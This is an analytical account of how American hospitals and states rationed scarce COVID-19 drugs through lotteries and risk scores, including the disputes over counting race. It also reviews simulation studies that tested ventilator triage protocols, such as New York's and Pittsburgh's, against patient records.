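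## Lotteries and point scores for scarce COVID-19 drugs, 2020 to 2022

American hospitals rarely applied their ventilator rules, but they rationed COVID-19 drugs patient by patient, and some used lotteries or point scores. The first shortage, in spring 2020, was of remdesivir, an antiviral for hospital patients. The second came in the winter of 2021–22, when two of the three available antibody treatments did not work against the Omicron variant and new antiviral pills had just arrived. Minnesota, Utah and New York counted race in deciding who should get these drugs, as England's QCovid model had counted ethnicity as a risk factor. All three states faced threats of legal action over this.

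### Remdesivir and the states

The federal government sent the first supplies of remdesivir directly to hospitals it had selected, and doctors objected that it had not explained its choices. It then handed distribution to the states. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* found public protocols in 33 states, and they had little in common. Florida supplied hospitals on request, and Vermont took requests by fax for patients who met the state's criteria. Other states allocated the drug according to the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital, or a formula based on the daily average of that number.

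A formula of this kind determines how much of the drug each hospital gets, but a hospital with 25 courses and 100 eligible patients still has to choose which patients to treat.

### The Pittsburgh lottery

The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (draft, 28 May 2020) proposed a weighted lottery, a random draw that deliberately gives some groups higher or lower chances. Its 14 contributors included Douglas White, whose points table Massachusetts had followed for ventilators, the ethicist Govind Persad, and three economists, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Parag Pathak.

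The hospital first divides the number of courses by the number of patients it expects over the period the supply must last. With 25 courses for 100 patients, the basic chance of receiving the drug is 25%. The hospital then adjusts that chance for each patient.

| Patient | Multiplier | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No special factor | 1 | 25 in 100 |
| From a disadvantaged area | 1.25 | 31 in 100 |
| Essential worker | 1.25 | 31 in 100 |
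| Both of these | 1.5 | 38 in 100 |
| Likely to die within a year from an end-stage condition | 0.5 | 13 in 100 |
| Likely to die within a year, and one of the first two factors | 0.75 | 19 in 100 |

A disadvantaged area is one of the most deprived 30% of neighbourhoods on the Area Deprivation Index, which is based on measures such as income and housing. Essential workers include grocery clerks and bus drivers as well as health staff.

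Staff draw a random number from 1 to 100 for each patient, in front of two witnesses, and offer the drug if the number is no higher than the patient's percentage chance. Suppose a bus driver and an office worker live on the same street in a prosperous area. The office worker has a 25% chance, and a bonus raises the bus driver's to 31%. If both draw 28, only the bus driver is offered the drug. The bonus changes the bus driver's result only for draws from 26 to 31.

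Each patient enters the lottery once, when they become eligible, so someone admitted on the last day has the same chance as someone admitted on the first. But the number of winners varies, and a hospital expecting 25 could easily get 20 or 30. The weights can also raise the average number of winners above the supply. If 60 of the 100 patients came from disadvantaged areas, about 29 would win on average, but there would be only 25 courses. The policy allowed hospitals to recalculate the chances as supply and patient numbers changed.

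The team running the draw was not to know patients' names, ages, sex, race or disabilities. As with ventilators in Massachusetts, patients could appeal against an error in their own details but not against the rule. The reduction in a patient's chances for a short life expectancy again depended on a doctor's forecast, and it outweighed either bonus. These patients still had some chance of getting the drug, whereas a points table may leave them none if supplies run out before the lowest group.

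RT Magazine reports that the lottery ran at 23 hospitals between May and July 2020 and made distribution more equitable. From June, the hospitals gave pregnant patients a higher chance in the lottery, according to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024).

### From winning the draw to getting the drug

Much fuller results exist for a later lottery in the same hospital system, UPMC. In December 2021, UPMC learned that it would receive 450 courses of Evusheld, an antibody that helped protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC restricted the draw to the 10,834 with the weakest immunity. UPMC found them by searching medical records, so nobody needed a well-connected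 doctor to nominate them.

The only weighting in this lottery gave patients two entries instead of one if their neighbourhood scored 80 or more out of 100 on the deprivation index. These patients made up 16.6% of the pool and 29.1% of those drawn. The share of Black patients rose less, from 7.1% of the pool to 9.1% of those drawn, but was 2.4% among those who received the drug.

| | All patients | Black patients | White patients |
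|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 10,834 | 767 | 9,822 |
| Drawn | 450 | 41 | 402 |
| Staff could not reach them | 86 | 10 | 75 |
| No longer eligible | 46 | 7 | 38 |
| Declined | 181 | 18 | 162 |
| Dropped out at scheduling | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Received the drug | 125 | 3 | 118 |

Without the extra entries, a draw would have picked about 32 Black patients, so the weighting added roughly nine offers. If the 41 Black patients offered the drug had received it at the same rate as White patients, 12 would have been injected instead of three. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even though the number injected is small.

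UPMC staff telephoned patients who might never have heard of the drug. The drug was free, but some patients faced a charge for the injection, and McCreary and colleagues report that people who refused often cited cost. UPMC had chosen to call patients itself partly because its records did not reliably show which doctor was treating a patient's immune condition.

The lottery achieved its stated aim for disadvantaged neighbourhoods. In the first round, 2.0% of patients from these areas received the drug, compared with 1.0% of everyone else, and they accepted offers at almost the same rate as other patients. Supplies arrived about every two weeks, and by the time UPMC ended the lottery in February 2022, it had offered the drug to everyone in this group.

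### Minnesota's score and statewide draw

Unlike Pennsylvania's guidelines, Minnesota's let hospitals consider race directly. The state ran a website where patients, relatives or doctors could enter a patient's details and get a referral to a clinic with antibodies. In its *Ethical Framework for Allocation of Monoclonal Antibodies during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the Minnesota Department of Health (2021) counted antibodies as scarce when doses or appointments fell below 125% of the coming week's expected need.

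The website then ranked patients by a score from 0 to 25, adapted from one at the Mayo Clinic. Two blogs critical of the policy, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Minnesota Government* and Power Line (2022), reproduced the points. Patients got 4 points for pregnancy, 4 for a weakened immune system, 2 for being 65 or over, 2 for being "Black, Indigenous or a Person of Color", and 1 for high blood pressure at 55 or over. According to Power Line, patients needed at least 4 points to get on the list. A healthy 66-year-old would have had 4 points if Black and 2 if White.

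Minnesota dropped the race points in the second week of January 2022. The Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022) dates the new guidance to 12 January. That day America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the former White House adviser Stephen Miller, threatened to sue. The Washington Free Beacon's *Minnesota Backtracks on Racial Rationing of COVID Drugs* dates the change to 11 January, a day after Miller, on Fox News, raised the possibility of legal action. But according to the Star Tribune story as reprinted in Red Lake Nation News (2022), officials had already been planning a revision because antibodies were so scarce. The timing does not show how much the threat mattered.

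The drugs soon became so scarce that not even all patients with 4 points could get a referral, so in January and February the website ran a weighted lottery among them. Higher scores brought better chances, and patients learned the result at once. Those who lost could not stay in for the next day's draw, because that would have favoured people who had managed to get tested early. *Using a web platform for equitable distribution of COVID-19 monoclonal antibodies* (2023), a case study by people who built and ran the system, reports that 77% of referrals during the lottery phase went to non-pregnant patients with 4 points or more, up from 43% before. Its description of the score leaves out the race points.

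The lottery also allowed a comparison between similar patients who did and did not get priority, which is almost absent from the history of ventilators. Unvaccinated people who did not get a referral had a 4.1 percentage point higher risk of hospitalisation than those who did. If the referrals caused this difference, about 24 referrals prevented one hospitalisation. Among vaccinated people, the difference was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

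Minnesota had not followed federal advice to put unvaccinated patients ahead of most vaccinated ones, and these results suggest that the state should have given vaccination status more weight. The results are not conclusive, because the website recorded referrals rather than treatment and relied on patients to report their own vaccinations. It was also available only in English, and 89% of the users who gave their race or ethnicity were non-Hispanic White.

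### Utah's risk score

Utah set separate thresholds by vaccination status. Its committee adopted a risk score in November 2020, and the Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Monoclonal Antibody Allocation Guidelines* (2021) give the version in force in September 2021. Patients got half a point per decade of age, 2 points each for diabetes, obesity and severely weakened immunity, and 1 point for each of several other illnesses. Men got 1 point, and anyone who was not White, or was Hispanic, got 2. To qualify, unvaccinated patients needed 5 points and most vaccinated patients needed 8.5.

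The committee had checked its score against patient records, which no state had reported doing for its ventilator rule. The score predicted hospitalisation with an AUROC of 0.82 in the 16,030 patients used to develop it and 0.80 in another 5,976. A threshold of 5 selected about 40% of infected people, including 81% of those who later went to hospital. A threshold of 8 selected 13% of infected people, including 51% of those who later went to hospital. The state could therefore move the threshold as supplies changed and know roughly what share of future hospital patients it would miss.

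The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reported that Utah raised the threshold for unvaccinated patients from 5 to 7.5 on 11 January 2022, as supplies fell. On 20 January, Utah removed the points for race and sex and set the threshold at 6. The table shows four unvaccinated people aged 55, all obese with high blood pressure and no other risk factors.

| Patient | Old score | September 2021 (5 needed) | 11 January (7.5 needed) | New score | 20 January (6 needed) |
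|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White woman | 6 | Yes | No | 6 | Yes |
| White man | 7 | Yes | No | 6 | Yes |
| Hispanic woman | 8 | Yes | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| Hispanic man | 9 | Yes | Yes | 6 | Yes |

In September, race made no difference to any of the four. Nine days before Utah abolished the race points, they decided who got treated.

The committee had anticipated the legal problem. Emails from September 2021, in McCulley, Shah and colleagues' *CSCs for Monoclonal Antibodies* (2021), show that it asked the federal Office for Civil Rights in November 2020 whether it could use race. The office, which had concluded its agreement with Utah on disability three months earlier, never replied, and with hospitals filling up, the committee went ahead. Brandon Webb, the infectious disease doctor who led the analysis, was surprised that nobody had yet sued.

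The emails began when a law professor at the University of Utah read the published guidelines and said the race points had "set off alarm bells". Her colleague Leslie Francis warned that legal academics seemed to agree that such points broke federal law. The points stayed for another four months. Then the Fox News host Tucker Carlson attacked the policy, and America First Legal threatened to sue. A state spokesman told Deseret News that a review of the score had nothing to do with Carlson. But when the points were removed, he cited "legal concerns", according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2022).

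The Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup introduced the new score in its *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022). The guidelines cite records of more than 188,000 infected Utahns, which still showed a significantly higher risk of hospitalisation in some racial and ethnic groups.

### New York's guidance in court

New York used risk groups instead of points. Its guidance of 27 December 2021 sorted patients into five groups by age, vaccination, immune status and risk factors, and told doctors that "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity should be considered a risk factor". The top group included people aged 65 and over who were not fully vaccinated and had at least one risk factor. A healthy, unvaccinated man of 66 could therefore qualify for the top group if he was Black but not if he was White.

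Three White men sued over the guidance. William Jacobson, a law professor at Cornell, filed the *Class-Action Complaint* (2022) in January, and Jonathan Roberts and Charles Vavruska brought a separate case. Eugene Heslin, a senior official in the state health department, defended the guidance under oath in *Declaration of Eugene Heslin, M.D., FAAFP* (2022). He called it "simply a suggestion" that did not replace a doctor's judgement and that the state would not enforce. He said he would expect a doctor choosing between a seriously unwell White patient and a person of colour with no symptoms or other illnesses to treat the White patient.

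That example does not address the dispute, because someone without symptoms was not eligible for the drugs at all, and the plaintiffs' complaint was about patients who were alike except for race. The guidance was also firmer than Heslin implied, since it told doctors to "adhere to" the state's priorities while supplies were low. In *Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022), Jacobson's lawyers, Consovoy McCarthy, disputed that it was merely guidance.

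No court decided whether the policy was lawful. In March 2022, federal judge Nicholas Garaufis dismissed the Roberts case for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a real or imminent injury. His *Memorandum & Order* (2022) stressed that the guidance set aside no doses by race and that doctors assessed each patient individually. Another judge dismissed Jacobson's case two weeks later.

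In *Roberts v. Bassett; Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld both dismissals. None of the three plaintiffs had caught COVID-19 during the shortage. The court reasoned that each would be harmed only if he fell ill during a new shortage, sought treatment in time, and saw a doctor who followed the guidance and denied or delayed treatment because of his race. One of the three judges, José Cabranes, added, speaking only for himself, that such guidance could raise "portentous legal issues" if someone with standing challenged it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the Roberts case in *Jonathan Roberts, et al. v. James V. McDonald* (2023).

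The state had declared the drugs widely available by 4 March 2022, about ten weeks after it issued the guidance. A shortage that short leaves almost no time for a patient to be refused, sue and get a ruling before it ends, so the threat of a lawsuit did more to change these rules than any judgment.

### Whether race belonged in the scores

Webb argued that counting race made the score more accurate. Among more than 100,000 infected Utahns, people of colour were 35–50% more likely to be hospitalised than White people, even after his team accounted for age, sex, symptoms, chronic illness and geography. Without race, the score would underestimate their risk and rank them behind White patients who were in no more danger. In a hypothetical example, two groups have the same score, but 10% of one and 14% of the other would need hospital care without treatment. A drug that prevents 70% of hospitalisations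 would prevent 7 for every 100 people treated in the first group and almost 10 in the second.

New York's evidence was less suited to the purpose. Heslin cited falls in life expectancy in 2020 of 3 years for Hispanic, 2.9 for Black and 1.2 for White Americans. These figures combine the risk of catching the virus with the risk of dying once infected, but only the second matters for a drug given to people who are already ill. He also cited a more relevant study, in which Black patients were more likely to need a ventilator or die than White patients with similar illnesses.

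Even if race belonged in Utah's score, 2 points was probably too many. The committee's accuracy figures imply that about 5% of people scoring from 5 to just under 7 went to hospital, compared with about 13% of those scoring from 7 to just under 9. Two extra points corresponded to more than double the risk, so an excess risk of 35–50% would justify about one point. This is a rough check, because the two estimates come from different sets of patients. The category was also crude, because everyone who was Hispanic or not White got the same 2 points, although the committee's later analysis found higher risk only in "certain" groups.

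The Volokh Conspiracy objected that a rich non-White patient would go ahead of a poor White patient of the same age and health. This criticism is fair, because the score did not measure poverty. Jacobson's *Class-Action Complaint* proposed relying on age, obesity, weakened immunity and other medical conditions instead. But Utah's score already counted all of these, and the difference in risk between White and non-White patients remained. The critics were also inconsistent. The Salt Lake Tribune pointed out that neither Carlson nor America First Legal objected to the point for being male, which rested on the same kind of statistical evidence.

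The legal objection is that federal civil rights law requires exceptional justification for basing decisions on race, however well race predicts risk. Webb's group admitted that it did not know why the risk was higher. This weakened its position, because a state that knew the cause, such as crowded housing or late diagnosis, could have measured that instead.

### Neighbourhood in place of race

Wisconsin justified its rule in much the same words as Utah but used an area's social vulnerability where Utah used race, according to a State of Wisconsin document. An area index also helps poor White patients, which answers the Volokh Conspiracy's objection, and is much safer legally for the state.

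Neighbourhood disadvantage is a weak substitute for race if the aim is to offset a racial difference in risk. In the UPMC lottery, 45% of Black patients lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, compared with 14% of White patients. But there were so many more White patients that they made up 79% of those with a second entry, and more than half of the Black patients did not get one. Utah's figures support this, since the racial difference in risk there persisted after Webb's team accounted for geography.

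If UPMC had given the second entry to every Black patient instead, which Pennsylvania did not allow, it would have drawn about 60 Black patients on average, compared with about 40 under the neighbourhood rule. If Black patients had then received the drug at the same rate as they did after that first draw, 60 offers would have led to four or five injections.

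## Tests of ventilator protocols against patient records, 2020 to 2026

From spring 2020 into 2026, researchers tested the states' ventilator rules against patient records. Most of the rules they tested would have saved more lives than a lottery, though usually not many more. New York's rule might have moved ventilators to patients with worse prospects. The findings on race differed between sets of hospitals.

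### How a retrospective simulation works

Researchers start with the records of patients who received ventilators, so they know who lived. They suppose the hospital had fewer ventilators, apply a protocol to decide which patients would have gone without one, and count all of those patients as dead.

Suppose four patients with SOFA scores of 3, 6, 9 and 13 all received ventilators, and the patients with scores of 3 and 9 survived. With only two machines, a rule that favours low scores would have treated the patients with scores of 3 and 6 and saved one of them. The simulation counts the patient with a score of 9 as a death caused by rationing. A lottery would also have saved one person on average, so the rule is no better than chance in this example.

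Researchers can test ventilator protocols against patient records because hospitals hardly ever rationed ventilators. If hospitals had followed a protocol, nobody would know how the patients they turned away would have done on a ventilator.

Some studies only sort patients into priority groups and compare the groups. Others simulate a shortage at a single moment, and a few follow a hospital system day by day as ventilators become free.

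### Two rules that chose different patients

Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, applied two rules to 40,439 intensive care admissions of patients on ventilators. The rules were New York's and White and Lo's original points table, which Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had followed. The records came from a database of 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, so none of the patients had COVID-19.

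New York's rule put 3,612 admissions (8.9%) in its lowest priority group, and White and Lo's rule put 1,738 (4.3%) in its own. Only 655 admissions were in both groups. White and Lo's rule gave its highest priority to 1,434 of the admissions that New York's rule ranked lowest, and New York's rule gave its highest priority to 580 of those that White and Lo's ranked lowest.

The two rules were bound to disagree about some patients, because White and Lo's table counts long-term illness against a patient and New York's rule does not. Among the treated patients each rule gave lowest priority, 39% under New York's and 56% under White and Lo's left hospital alive. Refusing all of these patients would have freed only 10.5% of ventilator hours under New York's rule and 5.0% under White and Lo's. In a worse shortage, a hospital would also have had to refuse patients with better prospects.

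The rankings also depended on when staff took the measurements. Wunsch and colleagues first used each patient's earliest readings in intensive care, then recalculated with the worst readings from the first 24 hours. This changed the SOFA score in 60% of admissions, and by at least two points in almost 19%. New York's lowest group grew from 8.9% of admissions to 11.3%. Neither choice is wrong, but a hospital's choice could determine whether a patient near a cut-off got a ventilator.

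### How well the scores sorted patients

Two later studies applied New York's rule to patients treated during the pandemic. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used 3,707 admissions to three Rochester-area hospitals between April 2020 and May 2021, about a third of them with COVID-19. Walsh and colleagues simulated a crisis of about 15 days, starting on 31 March 2020, in the New York City system with 263 ventilators, where 674 patients needed one.

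The table shows the share of ventilated patients who survived to leave hospital, grouped by the colour New York's rule would have given them at the start.

| Patients | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospitals, 2014–15 (Wunsch and colleagues) | 83% | 67% | 39% |
| Rochester, 2020–21 (Herington and colleagues) | 76% | 56% | 48% |
| New York City, spring 2020 (Walsh and colleagues) | 40% | 31% | 22% |

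The colours ranked patients correctly each time, although in New York City only the difference between red and blue was statistically significant. But a red patient in New York City that spring had about the same chance of surviving as a blue patient five years earlier. A SOFA score therefore does not correspond to a fixed risk of death, and a cut-off that identifies hopeless cases in one setting may not do so in another.

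Herington and colleagues then compared several protocols with a lottery. They drew random pairs of patients, gave each pair one ventilator, used the protocol to decide who got it, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Choosing between the two patients in a pair changes the number of survivors only if one would live on the ventilator and the other would die even with it. In Rochester, where 72.6% of patients survived, this was true of about 40 of every 100 pairs. A lottery would pick the survivor in 20 of those 40 pairs, and a rule with perfect foresight would pick the survivor in all 40. A rule could therefore save at most 20 more lives than a lottery per 200 patients, or 100 more per 1,000. The last column shows each protocol's result converted to an AUROC by the same arithmetic.

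| Protocol | Lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery | Life-years saved per 1,000 patients | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 0.65 |
| Colorado, December 2020 | 26.3 | 2,681 | 0.63 |
| Lowest SOFA score first, without bands | 16.6 | 842 | 0.58 |
| New York | 13.1 | 409 | 0.57 |
| Maryland hospitals | 8.5 | 423 | 0.54 |
| Perfect foresight | About 100 | – | 1 |

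New York's rule did only slightly better than a lottery because it usually chose between patients at random. In Rochester, 86% of patients were red, so in about three-quarters of the pairs both patients had the same colour and the rule required a random draw. The Task Force had decided not to treat a score of 5 as better than a score of 6. In these hospitals, ranking patients by their exact SOFA scores instead would have saved three or four more lives per 1,000.

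Herington and colleagues attribute Maryland's poor result to its bands, which are just as wide. Its penalty for existing illness may also have done harm. The records could not show whether a doctor expected a patient to die within a year, so the researchers used a score calculated from diagnosis codes. After they adjusted for SOFA and age, patients with higher illness scores were slightly more likely to survive. If this pattern is real, moving such patients down the list would increase deaths. But it may come from how diagnoses are recorded, since patients who live longer in hospital have more time to collect them, so it is weak evidence against Maryland's actual rule.

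The choice of protocol mattered most when there was one ventilator for every two patients. When there were nine ventilators for every ten patients, even allocating by age band saved only about 5 more people per 1,000 than a lottery.

SOFA's AUROC of 0.58 is far below the 0.77 it reached in large intensive care databases, probably mainly because those databases include many patients who never needed a ventilator. A triage officer has to rank patients who all need one, which is harder than telling a patient recovering from surgery from one in multiple organ failure.

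Jezmir and colleagues ran a similar test in 2021 on 2,272 ventilated patients with COVID-19. *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) reports that Colorado's rule ranked the likelier survivor higher 71% of the time among White patients and 63% among Black patients.

The revised Massachusetts score did better in the six Boston-area hospitals. Riviello and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79, but only about half of their 498 patients were ever on a ventilator. They also compared the score with a lottery among the 244 who were. If 30 of these patients had to go without a ventilator, choosing them by score would have caused 8 deaths and choosing them by lottery 23. The lottery figure looks too high, because about 63% of the ventilated patients survived and a random 30 would include about 19 survivors, but the score still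 does much better than the lottery. If 140 had to go without, the score would have caused 76 deaths and the lottery 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The score was good at identifying a few patients who were very likely to die and much weaker at ranking the rest.

### Age as a predictor

The best protocol in Rochester gave priority to the youngest patients, regardless of organ failure. Mikell and colleagues report that youngest-first also saved the most lives of any protocol tested in a 2021 simulation by Bhavani and colleagues, which included only patients with COVID-19.

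New York's Task Force had left age out partly because it thought age already affected any measure of overall health. The records do not support this for SOFA. In Wunsch and colleagues' data, the average age was 62.4 in New York's highest priority group and 62.9 in its lowest, so the rule hardly sorted patients by age. In Rochester, age predicted survival even after the researchers accounted for SOFA, and survival fell from 93% among patients under 25 to 50% among the oldest.

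Across thousands of admissions in Rochester, the protocols that saved the most lives also saved the most life-years, because younger patients were more likely to survive and likely to live longer afterwards. The two goals can still conflict in a choice between two particular patients.

Leaving age out might lead to more deaths, about 16 per 1,000 patients in the simulation of a severe shortage in Rochester, but this does not show that a hospital should rank patients by age. The Task Force also rejected age because it considered its use discriminatory, and a simulation cannot settle that objection. Herington and colleagues call the legal status of age-based protocols uncertain, and several states had promised federal officials not to use age cut-offs.

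### Taking ventilators back under New York's rule

In the Rochester study, a patient who received a ventilator kept it. Walsh and colleagues simulated New York's full rule, including the later reassessments, and found that most of the rationing would have happened at those reassessments. They ran the 15-day crisis 10,000 times because the rule's lotteries gave a different result each time. On average, 164 patients lost a ventilator or never got one. Staff would have withdrawn ventilators from 154 of them and refused one to the other 10 at the outset.

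To apply the rule, the researchers had to fill three gaps. Read literally, New York's chart has no colour for a new patient with a SOFA score of exactly 7. It also does not cover patients who score above 7 after more than five days on a ventilator, or those who still have a low and falling score after a week. Wunsch and colleagues had already found the first gap, and both teams treated a 7 as red. The Task Force had worked on the protocol for years without fixing the missing score.

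The more serious problem was that the patients selected to lose their ventilators survived more often than the newly intubated patients who would have received them. In reality the selected patients kept their ventilators, and 44.4% survived, compared with 34.8% of the newly intubated patients. If the two groups had the same prospects, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100 (P = .06), just above the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The evidence that the rule would have made things worse is therefore only suggestive, but there is no sign that the withdrawals would have saved lives, which was their purpose.

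The rule went wrong with patients who were neither improving nor deteriorating. About 45% of the patients it selected had been on a ventilator for a week or more and had either a moderate SOFA score or a low one that was not falling. Of these, 61% survived, compared with about 41% of all patients in the crisis. Patient B in the earlier comparison of three rules, whose score stayed at 5, was an invented example of such a patient. Half of the patients in this crisis needed a ventilator for 12 days or longer, so many who would recover had not yet begun to improve when a decision was due under a timetable meant for influenza.

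Walsh and colleagues tested a revision of New York's rule that divides the blue group by SOFA score on the day of the decision and takes ventilators from the patients with the highest scores first. The revision took ventilators from about 188 patients, compared with about 164 under the original rule, because the original left some machines with patients who soon died and freed them anyway. But only 25.3% of the patients the revision selected had survived in reality, so rationing would have caused about 47 deaths, compared with about 73 under the original. The researchers devised the revision after seeing how the original rule failed on these same patients, so it would probably do somewhat less well elsewhere.

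In the simulation, the triage committee would have had to take ventilators from up to 29 people on the worst day.

### Four findings on race

A protocol can disadvantage a racial group if its score overstates that group's risk of dying, or if the score is accurate but members of the group arrive at hospital more seriously ill.

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, used the same database as Wunsch and colleagues to test whether SOFA scores overstated Black patients' risk of death. They studied 95,549 Black and White intensive care patients, about a third of whom were on ventilators. Both groups had a median SOFA score of 4, but Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. Among patients scoring below 6, who had top priority under the Pittsburgh rule, 2.7% of Black patients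 and 3.8% of White patients died. Within the same hospital, Black patients in the top-priority group had 35% lower odds of death than White patients under Pittsburgh's bands, 30% lower under New York's and 27% lower under Maryland's.

Mikell and colleagues cite another figure from the paper, 2% lower odds at equal scores, which makes the gap sound trivial. That figure comes from the interaction between race and score, so it appears to describe how the gap changes with each additional SOFA point, not the whole gap.

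Part of the gap came from SOFA's kidney component, which is based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. If one man's normal level is 1.3 mg/dL and another's is 1.1, the first gets a point and the second does not. One point can raise a patient's score from 5 to 6 and move him out of the highest-priority group. The clotting component instead understated Black patients' risk, and the other four showed no significant difference.

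Age probably also contributed, since the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average and SOFA does not include age. Adjusting for age, existing illness and diagnosis narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

Miller and colleagues estimated that in a severe shortage Pittsburgh's bands would wrongly deny top priority in 2,601 of 16,688 admissions of Black patients. This estimate is probably too high because of how they adjusted the cut-off. They raised it for Black patients until the Black and White patients given top priority had the same average death rate, which took two extra SOFA points. But the fairness of a cut-off depends on the patients close to it. Among patients scoring 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died, a fairly small difference, so a two-point allowance would probably put some Black patients ahead of White patients with better prospects.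 Obermeyer and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2019 by comparing patients close to the cut-off.

In *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) tested a rule much like Pittsburgh's at two Florida hospitals. Medical students scored 1,127 patients every day for up to two months in mid-2020. After adjustment, Black and White patients had the same priority scores on average, with a margin of error of about 12% either way. Adding points for existing illness lowered the priority of 16% of patients in each group.

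This is good news about the Florida rule, but it does not contradict Miller and colleagues, because Gershengorn and colleagues compared patients' priority, not their survival. Black and White patients in the national database also had the same median score. The bias appeared only when researchers compared death rates among patients with the same score, just as the spending algorithm's bias appeared only when researchers compared how ill people with the same score were.

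In Boston, Riviello and colleagues found that a triage score put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients (P = .046). The score was about as accurate for Black patients as for White patients, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78, and showed no clear sign of overstating Black patients' risk. But 72% of the Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the White patients, and the researchers concluded that Black patients were more seriously ill when acute and long-term illness were combined. If only the top priority group had received ventilators, rationing would have killed 44% of the Black patients on ventilators and 29% of the other patients on ventilators.

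The Boston result is fragile because it rests on 12 Black patients in the lowest group, and neither organ failure nor existing illness differed significantly by race on its own. If the result is right, better prediction would not help. Riviello and colleagues suggest keeping the severity score and adding a weight for equity. They found that a lottery would have increased total deaths without consistently helping any racial group.

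The Rochester data showed the opposite pattern. Every protocol except the lottery gave ventilators to at least a slightly larger share of Black and Hispanic patients than of White patients. Under the age bands, 60% of Black patients and 47% of White patients received one. Compared with a lottery, the age bands saved 102 lives per 1,000 Black patients and 4 per 1,000 White patients, while New York's rule saved 16 and 14. Herington and colleagues argue that choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality would be "levelling down", because Black patients would lose a great deal and White patients would gain little. But White patients would gain about 9 lives per 1,000, as many as Maryland's whole rule saved.

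### Why the findings conflict

The patients' ages explain much of the difference between Boston and Rochester. In Rochester, Black patients were eight years younger than White patients on average and had slightly lower SOFA scores. In Boston, the median ages were 68 and 69, so Black patients had no such advantage, and they were much more likely than White patients to have COVID-19. Herington and colleagues think their results also depended on which local patients their hospitals treated. Rochester has two large hospital systems, and poorer Black patients may have gone to the other one. The hospitals in the Boston study were also not the region's main provider for people without good insurance.

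The same protocol can therefore favour a group in one city and disadvantage it in another. A hospital could not learn from a single national study how a protocol would affect its own patients.

Missing measurements also affect the results, because most of the researchers counted them as normal. In New York City about half of the daily scores lacked at least one component, most often the liver, because staff had not run the blood test, or the brain, because the patient was sedated and paralysed. Nearly a third of the patients rated red when they were first put on a ventilator were missing three or more of the six components. They had low scores because nobody had measured how ill they were, and only 20% of them survived, about the same as in the blue group. When Walsh and colleagues left such patients out, the red group did significantly better than the yellow.

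A hospital could fix this by requiring a complete set of tests before ranking anyone. But patients who arrive close to death are the least likely to have results ready, and laboratories may run short of supplies at the same time as the wards.

### Colorado's revised score

Colorado changed its score in response to the evidence on race. Its December 2020 rule used the ordinary SOFA score. Herington and colleagues report that in 2021 the state replaced this with a modified version meant to reduce the racial bias attributed to creatinine. Their simulation used the December version, so its good result does not show how the revised score would perform. None of the other simulations described here tested the revised score either.

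Giving kidney failure less weight in SOFA would probably bring a modest benefit at most. Creatinine explained only part of the gap that Miller and colleagues found. Kidney failure is also one of the better predictors of death in SOFA, according to a study that Walsh and colleagues cite, so giving it less weight could make the score less accurate for everyone. Mikell and colleagues mention that hospitals could keep the information by measuring kidney function with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, but this would require a separate test for each patient.

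### What simulations leave out

The assumption that everyone refused a ventilator dies is the easiest to challenge. Riviello and colleagues defend it for Boston, where doctors were by then ventilating patients only after other treatments had failed. It is less safe for the 2014 and 2015 records, when ventilators were plentiful. Wunsch and colleagues note that some patients might do better with other treatment, such as lying face down. If most patients who could survive without a ventilator have low SOFA scores, a rule that gives priority to patients with low scores saves fewer lives than the simulations suggest.

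Doctors' decisions also affect the outcomes. In the database that Wunsch and colleagues used, 47% of New York's lowest-priority group had a do-not-resuscitate order or some other limit on treatment by the end of their stay in intensive care, compared with 22% of the highest-priority group. Some patients whose scores predicted death may have died because doctors and families, seeing the same failing organs, decided to stop treatment, which would make the score look more accurate than it is.

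Patient records are least useful for testing rules that depend on a doctor's judgement. Wunsch and colleagues tested White and Lo's original table, which listed diagnoses, because they could not easily apply the revised one to old records. The switch to individual assessment after the disability complaints of 2020 made the written rules fairer, but also made it harder to check whether patients were treated more fairly.

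### Eight strategies on one platform

The studies are hard to compare because they differ in patients, timing and method. In May 2026 Walsh and colleagues published a simulation platform that runs eight strategies on the same 2,365 ventilated patients from New York City in spring 2020. The strategies are a lottery, first-come-first-served, New York's rule, the repaired version of that rule, and protocols from Maryland, Pittsburgh, the University of California and Saskatchewan.

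The platform follows the hospital system day by day, with triage at 10 each morning. The crisis ends only after two consecutive days with spare ventilators. The researchers read patients' charts by hand to judge whether each illness was severe enough to count under each protocol. They also tested the assumption that patients who lost a ventilator would die, by letting some of them survive in 10% or 30% of runs.

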